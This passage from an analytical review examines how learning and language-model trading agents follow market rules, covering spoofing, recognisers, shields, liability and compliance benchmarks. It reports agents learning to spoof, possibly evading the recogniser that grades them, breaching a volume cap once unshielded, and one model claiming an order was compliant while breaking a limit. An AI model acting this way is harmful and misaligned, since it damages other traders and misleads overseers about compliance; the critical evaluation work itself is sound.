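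Action reranking changes the choice of action instead. Without guidance, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's estimated value. Reranking replaces Q with Q(1 − Θ), and computes Θ as if the agent had already taken the action. Suppose the estimated values are 3 for cancelling and 2 for waiting. Without reranking, the agent cancels 73% of the time. If Θ is 0.9 for cancelling and 0 for waiting, reranking lowers that to 15%. It makes cancelling less likely but doesn't rule it out, as a shield would. The formula has the opposite effect when values are negative. With values of −2 for cancelling and −1 for waiting, the same Θ scores raise the chance of cancelling from 27% to 69%.

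| Agent | Mean profit | Mean recogniser score | Mean result of order-book traders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unable to cancel | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| No guidance | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Reward shaping | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| Action reranking | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the unguided agent inadvertently learned to spoof, and that the guided agents made good profits without spoofing. The first conclusion is fairly convincing. The reward did not refer to spoofing, and the agent's score was close to the 0.842 of a spoofing policy Byrd had written by hand. But that policy used the same facts and actions as the agent, so he already knew that the agent could carry out the strategy. The profit of 61,764 is for one order size, and the unguided agent made 120,997 with a smaller one. The score of 0.755 is an average over all sizes.

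### Whether a low score means less harm

The conclusion about the guided agents is weaker, because the same recogniser trains and grades them. Byrd acknowledges that his paper defines spoofing as a high score. If training finds a sequence that misleads other traders just as much but scores lower, that sequence counts as a success. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), earlier work found that spoofing can adapt to evade successively better detectors, but becomes less effective as it does.

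The other traders' results, which do not depend on the recogniser, suggest that harm can remain even when the score is low. Order-book traders lost about 1,800 on average alongside the agent that could not cancel, but about 84,000 to 86,000 alongside the guided agents. The order-book trader nearest the exchange gained about 2,100 in the first case and lost between 10,900 and 12,100 in the second.

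This is a reading of Byrd's table, and he emphasises a different comparison. He correctly describes the guided agents as less disruptive, because guidance cut the order-book traders' losses by almost nine-tenths relative to the unguided agent. The remaining losses were still more than 45 times as large as when the agent could not cancel orders.

The order-book traders' losses alone do not prove manipulation. The agent that could not cancel also could not post waiting orders, so the comparison changes two things. A guided agent might have earned some of its profit lawfully by posting orders it was willing to fill. Rerunning the experiment with the agent's waiting orders hidden from the order-book traders would help show whether those orders caused the losses. If the losses stayed the same, the displayed orders were probably not the cause.

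A second recogniser, trained on different spoofing strategies and used only for grading, would also make the low scores more credible. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only the behaviour that the recogniser detects, and suggests using several recognisers together.

### Other ways a learning agent can manipulate a market

Later work suggests that spoofing is not the only kind of price manipulation an agent can learn. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent that had to start and end with no shares, so any expected profit had to come from its own effect on the price. In their simulated market, large orders moved the price less per share than small ones. After 500 training episodes, the agent had learned to build up a position gradually and sell it at the end.

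The strategy made a statistically significant profit at low and medium volatility, but not at high volatility. Tsaknaki and colleagues estimated the high level from Microsoft's share price, and the medium level is less than a fifth of it. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent could profit at a realistic level of volatility. The reward formula may also have produced part of the strategy. As printed, it rewards the agent for buying at each step, although buying costs cash, and the agent traded in the opposite direction when the researchers reversed the sign of this reward. They do not claim that reinforcement learning creates opportunities for manipulation where a market has none.

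A recogniser trained on spoofing would probably miss this strategy, because every order is a real trade and the agent cancels nothing. Tsaknaki and colleagues use a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on intent. A round trip counts as manipulation if its expected profit is positive. But expected profit is an average over all the ways prices could have moved, so a checker would need a model of the market as well as the trace.

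*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) examines a trading agent that also writes social media posts with a language model. A formula over orders and fills could not detect manipulation through those posts. Coordination between agents is another difficulty. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise.

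None of this shows how common such behaviour would be in practice. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes that spoofing by agents "arises often", based on earlier studies, including the finding that a profit-maximising agent can learn to spoof. That conclusion seems too strong for results from a few simulated markets.

### Liability when no person intended the manipulation

If Byrd's unguided agent traded in a real futures market, the firm using it could argue that no person intended to cancel the agent's orders. Byrd thinks inadvertent spoofing may not currently be a violation, given the CFTC's position on recklessness. Joseph Hall (2026), a different Hall from the one at the Bank of England, raises the same problem for securities law in a Law360 article. The law often assumes that an identifiable human made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control, but with agentic AI there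 may be no such person.

One response is to look for intent in the system's design. *Operational Agency* treats an AI system's goal-directedness, which it compares to a company's policy, as a proxy for a culpable state of mind. In its example, a reward function explicitly designed to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe.

In trading, this approach works best when the designer has written the manipulation into the reward. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) did this for research in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, where a simulated "manipulator" earns a bonus for turnover as a stand-in for wash trading and front-running. A firm that used such a bonus to create false volume would have trouble denying its purpose. Byrd's agent is a harder case because its reward was ordinary profit, which honest trading firms also pursue.

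Another response is to test for negligence instead of intent. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts responsibility based on intention, which requires that someone chose freely and actually knew the relevant facts, with responsibility based on risk, which requires that they caused the damage and should have avoided a reasonably foreseeable consequence. After Byrd's experiment, a firm that lets a profit-maximising agent post and cancel orders freely would struggle to argue that spoofing was unforeseeable.

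However, proving negligence does not satisfy a statute that requires intent, so a regulator would have to rely on other rules, such as the duty to maintain adequate controls or the UK ban on contributing to disorderly markets. Ashton and Franklin object to relying on negligence alone. They argue that when intent is what makes an act wrong, refusing to look for it in an algorithm leaves the law unenforceable.

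What the firm knows can also change while the agent is running. Suppose a recogniser flags the agent's orders on Monday, a compliance officer reads the report on Tuesday, and the firm leaves the agent running until Friday. The firm could plausibly claim that nobody knew what the agent was doing on Monday, but not on Friday. Knowing about the orders may not amount to intending them, but it would make the firm's position much worse.

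This gives a firm a reason not to run a recogniser, since the scores could become evidence. Byrd proposes that regulators recommend or require several recognisers, which would weaken that incentive, at least if a firm without them had to explain why.

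## What compliance costs, and what zero violations shows

Byrd's guided agents earned about a third as much as his unguided one, and Sulc's compliant agent earned 28% less than the unrestricted agent. Obeying a rule could explain these gaps, but so could differences in how well the agents in each comparison learned their tasks.

The cost of compliance is the gap between the best policies that exist with and without the rule:

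cost of compliance = J(best unrestricted policy) − J(best rule-abiding policy)

In the four-day example, this cost was 1. The gated policy lost a further 4, but this does not count as a compliance cost because retraining the agent with the gate in place would recover it.

### Why a rule can seem to pay for itself

The cost of compliance can never be negative. An agent with no rule to follow is still free to act exactly like the best rule-abiding agent, so its best result is at least as good. (This assumes that both agents have the same market, the same information and the same measure of success.)

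Trained agents can give a different impression because they usually fall short of the best. Suppose the best unrestricted policy would earn $100 and the best rule-abiding one $96. If training leaves the unrestricted agent $10 short of its best and the rule-abiding agent $3 short, they earn $90 and $93, and the rule seems to have made money. In general:

measured difference = cost of compliance + shortfall of the rule-abiding agent − shortfall of the unrestricted agent

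Here that is 4 + 3 − 10 = −3.

A restriction can help an agent learn by keeping it away from bad actions. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), correcting an agent's unsafe actions during training lets it learn from less data and occasionally improves its final performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports faster training and higher average rewards for a drifting vehicle. The filter corrected the vehicle heavily at first and less as the agent improved. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), filtered agents committed no violations during training on two tasks and performed at least as well as unconstrained agents. However, these are general methods from control, where an unsafe action usually hurts performance anyway.

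Compliance can lower an agent's return noticeably when the forbidden action earns reward. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), also a general study, includes a simulation with a rule against killing. Under strict compliance, every training method earned between 5.2 and 6.2 points less than the unconstrained agent, a loss of about 16%. Since the loss was nearly the same across methods, the rule probably caused most of it. Allowing one violation per episode reduced the loss to just under 3 points for the two methods compared. In another case, the unconstrained agent chose the forbidden action, a pre-emptive strike, only about 1.4 times in 100,000 steps, so the rule hardly restricted it. Counting how often an unconstrained agent breaks a rule is therefore a useful first check on whether the rule can reduce return much.

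### Selling 100,000 shares under a volume cap

Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, trained an agent on a common trading-desk task, selling 100,000 shares of one stock within a simulated 390-minute trading day. The simulated market included two exchanges, two market makers and more than a thousand other traders. Every minute, the agent chose how many shares to sell on each exchange and the lowest price it would accept.

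They measured performance by implementation shortfall. This is the total slippage from the price at the time of the decision to trade, including fees, the bid–ask spread and the order's own effect on the price (*TT-DAC-PS*, 2026). It is usually given in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. For 100,000 shares at $50, a shortfall of 2 basis points is $1,000.

They trained the agent for 4,000 simulated days with PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO raises the probability of actions that did better than expected, but gives the policy no reason to change much in a single update. If A is an action's advantage and ρ is its new probability divided by its old one, the objective for that action is

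min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, the limits that Borjigin and He used. Suppose the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time. The objective rises until the new policy chooses it 12% of the time and then stays flat. For a bad action, it stops rewarding further cuts at 8%.

The agent had to obey three rules:

- In any minute, it could sell at most 10% of the volume on each exchange.
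- It could not offer shares too far below the best bid, for example more than 0.5% below.
- It could not trade with itself.

A shield projected each proposed order onto these limits, cutting an oversized order to the cap and raising a price that was too low. The training program still penalised the original proposal by $0.005 times the size of the violation. The shield does not look ahead, so it is a gate, though one that corrects orders instead of rejecting them. That is enough for these rules because the agent can always comply by selling less.

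Borjigin and He then ran the agent and several alternatives on the same 100 new simulated days. The alternatives included TWAP, which sells at a constant rate, and VWAP, which sells more when volume is high. They gave VWAP each day's volume pattern in advance, which made it harder to beat.

| Strategy | Mean shortfall (basis points) | Standard deviation | Largest share of a minute's volume | Violations a day |
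| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| "Unconstrained" agent | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| VWAP | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| TWAP | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Sell everything at once | 5.50 | 4.5 | about 100% | 0 |

The shielded agent did worse than the unconstrained one by an average of 0.10 basis points, or $50 on a $5 million order, but its results varied less from day to day and its worst days were less costly. The difference in means was not statistically significant (p about 0.3), and Borjigin and He conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between compliance and performance in normal markets.

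### How much the cap really cost

Compliance can have a real cost even when the measured difference is not statistically significant. With 100 paired days, a difference of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.3 imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.29. The upper end is about as large as the shielded agent's entire advantage over VWAP. Borjigin and He's intervals for each strategy also look too narrow. A standard deviation of 1.8 over 100 days gives a margin of about ±0.35 for the shielded agent's mean, but the paper reports ±0.10.

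The comparison agent traded without the shield, but it had trained with penalties for breaking the same limits. It averaged 1.7 violations over 390 minutes, so it was already close to compliant, and the shield had little left to prevent. An agent trained on shortfall alone might have broken the cap more often and gained more by doing so.

Their test of different caps gives a better idea of the cost.

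| Volume cap | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortfall with shield (basis points) | 3.5 | 2.15 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.85 |

With a cap of 20% or more, the shielded agent beat the unconstrained agent's 2.05 basis points. An agent with no cap could have made the same trades, so the true cost of the cap can't be negative. Either the unconstrained agent fell short of its best or the differences are noise. Measured against the 50% cap instead, the 10% cap costs about 0.30 basis points, three times the headline figure, and the 5% cap costs 1.65.

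Borjigin and He also halved the number of market makers and random traders. The shielded agent's shortfall rose to about 3.1 basis points, compared with 3.0 for the unconstrained agent, which often took 15–20% of the volume to finish on time. They describe this gap as an inherent trade-off in very thin markets, although they treat the same 0.1 basis point gap as negligible in the normal market.

Borjigin and He did not test a market too thin to complete the order, where the cap would probably cost the most. Selling 100,000 shares under a 10% cap requires a daily volume of at least a million shares. If only 800,000 trade, the agent can sell at most 80,000, and the cost of compliance depends on what the remaining 20,000 are worth the next morning. They suggest an emergency override with human approval but did not model one.

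In another test, increasing the network delay from 50 to 500 milliseconds raised the shielded agent's shortfall to about 2.55, while VWAP's stayed at about 2.4. By the paper's own figures, VWAP did better, although the paper says the shielded agent still beat the simple strategies by a clear margin.

The printed reward settings are also hard to reconcile with the results. The penalty for unsold shares is $0.001 each, so an agent that sells nothing is penalized $100. At $50 a share, the shielded agent's average shortfall costs $1,075. With those settings the agent should have sold nothing, yet it completed every order. A small penalty for slow trading may explain this, but Borjigin and He don't give its size. According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reinforcement learning results are highly sensitive to the experimental setup, so papers should specify their rewards,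 trading costs and assumptions about fills. Without these details, another team that measured a different cost of compliance could not tell whether the rule or the settings caused the difference.

### What the zero covers

The shielded agent could not have made a self-trade, because it only sold and a self-trade also needs a buy order. Its zero violations therefore don't show that the shield prevents self-trades. Borjigin and He describe how a version for two-way trading would cancel or block crossing orders, but they did not test it.

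The other limits apply to one minute at a time. In temporal logic they have the form G(v ≤ 0.10V), where v is the agent's volume in the current minute and V is the market's. Checking these limits requires no memory of past trades and no countdown, so the experiment doesn't show how well a projection shield would handle a repurchase window or a close-out deadline.

A cap on every minute is also stricter than a cap on every five minutes. If the agent stays under 10% in each of five minutes, it is under 10% for the five together, but the reverse isn't true. A five-minute cap would therefore cost a firm no more than the per-minute cap.

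V is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows a minute's volume until the minute is over. Borjigin and He describe V in one place as an estimate for the current minute and in another as recent volume. Suppose 2,000 shares traded in the last minute, so the shield lets the agent sell 200. If the agent sells all 200 and only 1,000 shares trade in the current minute, it has taken 20% of the volume. Whether this counts as a violation depends on which volume the checker uses for V.

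The violations column is also questionable, because it does not apply the same test to all five strategies. Selling everything at once took about 100% of a minute's volume, ten times the cap, yet the table lists zero violations for that strategy. Perhaps Borjigin and He counted violations only for the learning agents.

Borjigin and He also propose a cryptographic audit. A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so a regulator could confirm that an agent kept to its cap without seeing its orders. They generated no such proofs, although the abstract presents them as part of the system. Instead, they checked the trading logs directly and passed them to a mock verifier. Even a real proof would cover only the orders in the log and the limits as encoded, so it could not reveal a missing account or a wrong estimate of V.

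### Taking the shield away

Zero violations with a shield is weak evidence that the policy has learned to follow the rules. In one run, Borjigin and He switched the shield off halfway through the day. When volume jumped on one exchange, the agent sold about 20% of that minute's volume, twice the cap, and got slightly better prices. They say it exploited its new freedom. If they did not retrain it at that point, more likely the policy was already proposing such orders and the shield had been reducing them. The penalties on its raw proposals had evidently not taught it to respect the cap.

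Other training methods can make agents better at following the rule without enforcement. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) tests agents that manage a portfolio under an investment mandate, a set of limits on how a manager may invest. After training, without anything checking or correcting their trades, the agents broke the mandate on 4.8% of days, compared with 33.4% for agents trained with a simple penalty and 96–98% for unconstrained agents.

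How much compliance hurt performance depends on the measure. The mandate-trained agents returned about 41% over the test period, while the unconstrained ones returned 92–116%. But the mandate-trained agents also took less risk, with annual volatility of 0.12 instead of about 0.20 and a largest fall from a peak of about 25% instead of 30%. Their Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, was only about 0.1 lower. A client who chose the mandate to limit risk might be satisfied with this result, but one who wanted growth would consider the lost return a heavy cost.

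A rate of 4.8% is far too high for a legal prohibition, so a firm would still need a gate. Even a perfect test record would be weak evidence for an unshielded policy. If such a policy breaks no rule on 100 independent test days, its true rate of days with a violation could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would almost certainly break a rule at least once in a 250-day year. With a correct shield, the assurance comes from the shield's design, and the 100 clean days mainly help show that the software has no obvious bugs.

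### Gates that leave a detector nothing to find

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi et al., November 2026) tested two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as traders. The models received instructions in a prompt and were not trained under the rules, so the results show how a gate affects an existing agent's performance, not how well an agent can learn to trade with one.

Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders, its fills and the reasons for any rejections, and then chose its next orders. In one task it had to buy a fixed quantity cheaply, and neither model triggered an alert. In the other it was a market maker, quoting prices to both buyers and sellers, and every alert was for a self-trade.

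Without a gate, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions when its prompt described only the task. With the gate, it did so in none. Without a gate, a one-sentence reminder about conduct cut the number to 2 of 30 and had no detectable effect on Sonnet's fills. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and the same reminder reduced its fills without a detectable benefit.

The gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills (the smaller of the quantities it bought and sold) by about 15%. Of the gate's 89 rejections, 63 came from a limit on how many price levels the model could quote, 16 from self-trade prevention, and 9 from a cap on its total open orders. A firm that only wanted to prevent self-trades could probably do so while losing far fewer fills, but Nandi and colleagues did not test that check on its own.

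Lost fills are also an imperfect measure of cost. In a separate test with scripted traders, a cap on open orders cut one patient market maker's volume by 31% but did not detectably change its profit, so the trades it lost may not have been worth much.

With the gate in place, zero alerts were certain before the sessions began. The detector checks fills for self-trades, but the gate had already rejected every order that could cause one. A detector will likewise have nothing to catch whenever the gate in front of it is stricter. Suppose 10 lots are normally available at the best price. The gate caps an account's open orders on one side at twice that amount, or 20 lots, and the detector raises an alert at three times, or 30 lots. Once the gate has accepted an order, fills and cancellations can only make it smaller. The total therefore never reaches 30 lots, so the absence of alerts doesn't show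 whether the detector works.

A firm can learn about the detector only by running it on orders that did not pass through the gate. Even then, a detector covers only the patterns its designers thought of. Nandi and colleagues found that trading that raises no alerts can still exploit the market.

If a compliance report counts violations using the same formula and propositions that the shield uses to block them, it will always show zero unless the software fails. A labelling error would go undetected because both rely on the same labels. An independent check would have to compute the labels from different records, such as the broker's statements.

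### Counting attempts

Rejected orders show what an agent would have done without the gate. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted them for several language models, which again traded from prompts and were not trained under the rules. Each session had 30 decisions over ten simulated days. The rulebooks included simplified US, Hong Kong and mainland Chinese rules, such as the ban on same-day resale and the 10% daily price limit. A fixed program checked every order and executed only those that passed.

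| Model | Orders rejected | Orders breaking a trading rule | Decisions with an executed order | Sessions with no orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 15.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 11.5% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 26.2% | 17.2% |

The remaining rejections had causes such as too little cash. Astra appears the most compliant, but it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, and Luo and colleagues count these as sessions with no rejections. Excluding them raises the average rejection rate to about 15% for Astra, 13% for Claude Fable and 23% for Kimi, which puts Astra behind Claude Fable. When the prompt told Astra to be conservative, it stayed out of the market in 85% of sessions. Violation counts should therefore be reported with a measure of trading activity.

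In one trace, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, correctly identified a breach of the price limit but still placed the order. It wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% limit, then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. The program rejected the order for breaking the price limit. The order also broke the resale rule, because the model had bought 100 of the shares that day. The model could not have calculated this from its prompt, which left out same-day purchases and its previous decisions.

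Luo and colleagues also gave some models the missing figures. Astra's rejection rate was 7.8% with the figures and 7.7% without them, and Claude Fable's was 12.3% with them and 12.0% without. Each setting had at most two sessions, which is too few to rule out a benefit, but the results suggest that a model can have the necessary facts and still send a forbidden order.

An earlier run with DeepSeek V4 Pro relaxed enforcement but still recorded which orders the original rules would have rejected. The share of such orders barely changed, from 24.2% to 24.5%. The model executed orders on 38.0% of decisions instead of 31.6%, and 305 forbidden orders went through. Enforcement had almost no influence on what the model proposed, which isn't surprising because each prompt started afresh and never mentioned earlier rejections. Removing the rules from the prompt, however, raised the share of orders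 that broke a trading rule from 10.0% to 21.7%.

Using a second model as the checker introduces other errors. Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to judge 128 orders that the program had rejected. It wrongly approved 8 of them when it saw only the rules, the order and the account, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. When they told it to check each figure explicitly, it approved only 2. The other models showed no clear change in either case. These errors are another reason to use a fixed check for simple limits.

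### Comparing the studies

The studies count different things, so their violation rates cannot be ranked against one another. Borjigin and He's unconstrained agent averaged 1.7 violations a day, which would be about 0.4% of minutes if each fell in a different minute. If the violations were independent, at least one would have occurred on about 82% of days. The agent therefore looks almost compliant when measured by minutes, but almost as bad as the unconstrained portfolio agents when measured by days. The performance results cannot be ranked either, because the studies report shortfall, profit, return or fills, which do not convert into one another.

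The rules also differ in how much history they need. The repurchase rule needs the past 30 days and the resale rule needs everything since the start of the day, while a volume cap needs at most a few minutes of data. Only Sulc's experiment used reinforcement learning to train an agent on a temporal logic formula for a rule that needs a longer history, and it is also the smallest of the experiments.

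| Study | Rule | Enforcement | Violations | Performance | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borjigin and He | Volume cap and price limit | Projection shield and penalties | 0 a day, against 1.7 | Shortfall of 2.15 basis points, against 2.05 | "Unconstrained" agent also trained with penalties |
| *Internalizing Investment Mandates* | Investment mandate | Training under the mandate, then no shield | 4.8% of days, against 96–98% | Return of about 41%, against 92–116% | Return and risk fell together |
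| Sulc | No repurchase after a loss sale | Differentiable penalty | 0 in nine steps, against 1 | Profit 28% lower | One pair of very short sequences |
| Byrd | Order patterns that resemble spoofing | Recogniser that guides rewards or actions | Mean score of 0.04–0.07, against 0.76 | Profit about two-thirds lower | Same recogniser trains and grades |
| Nandi and colleagues | Self-trades and limits on open orders | Gate on a prompted model | Self-trades in 0 of 60 Sonnet sessions, against 12 of 60 | About 15% fewer two-sided fills | Most rejections had nothing to do with self-trades |
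| Luo and colleagues | Resale ban, price limits, short-sale limits | Gate on prompted models | 9–19% of orders rejected, none of those executed | Orders executed on 16–38% of decisions | Trades never move the price |
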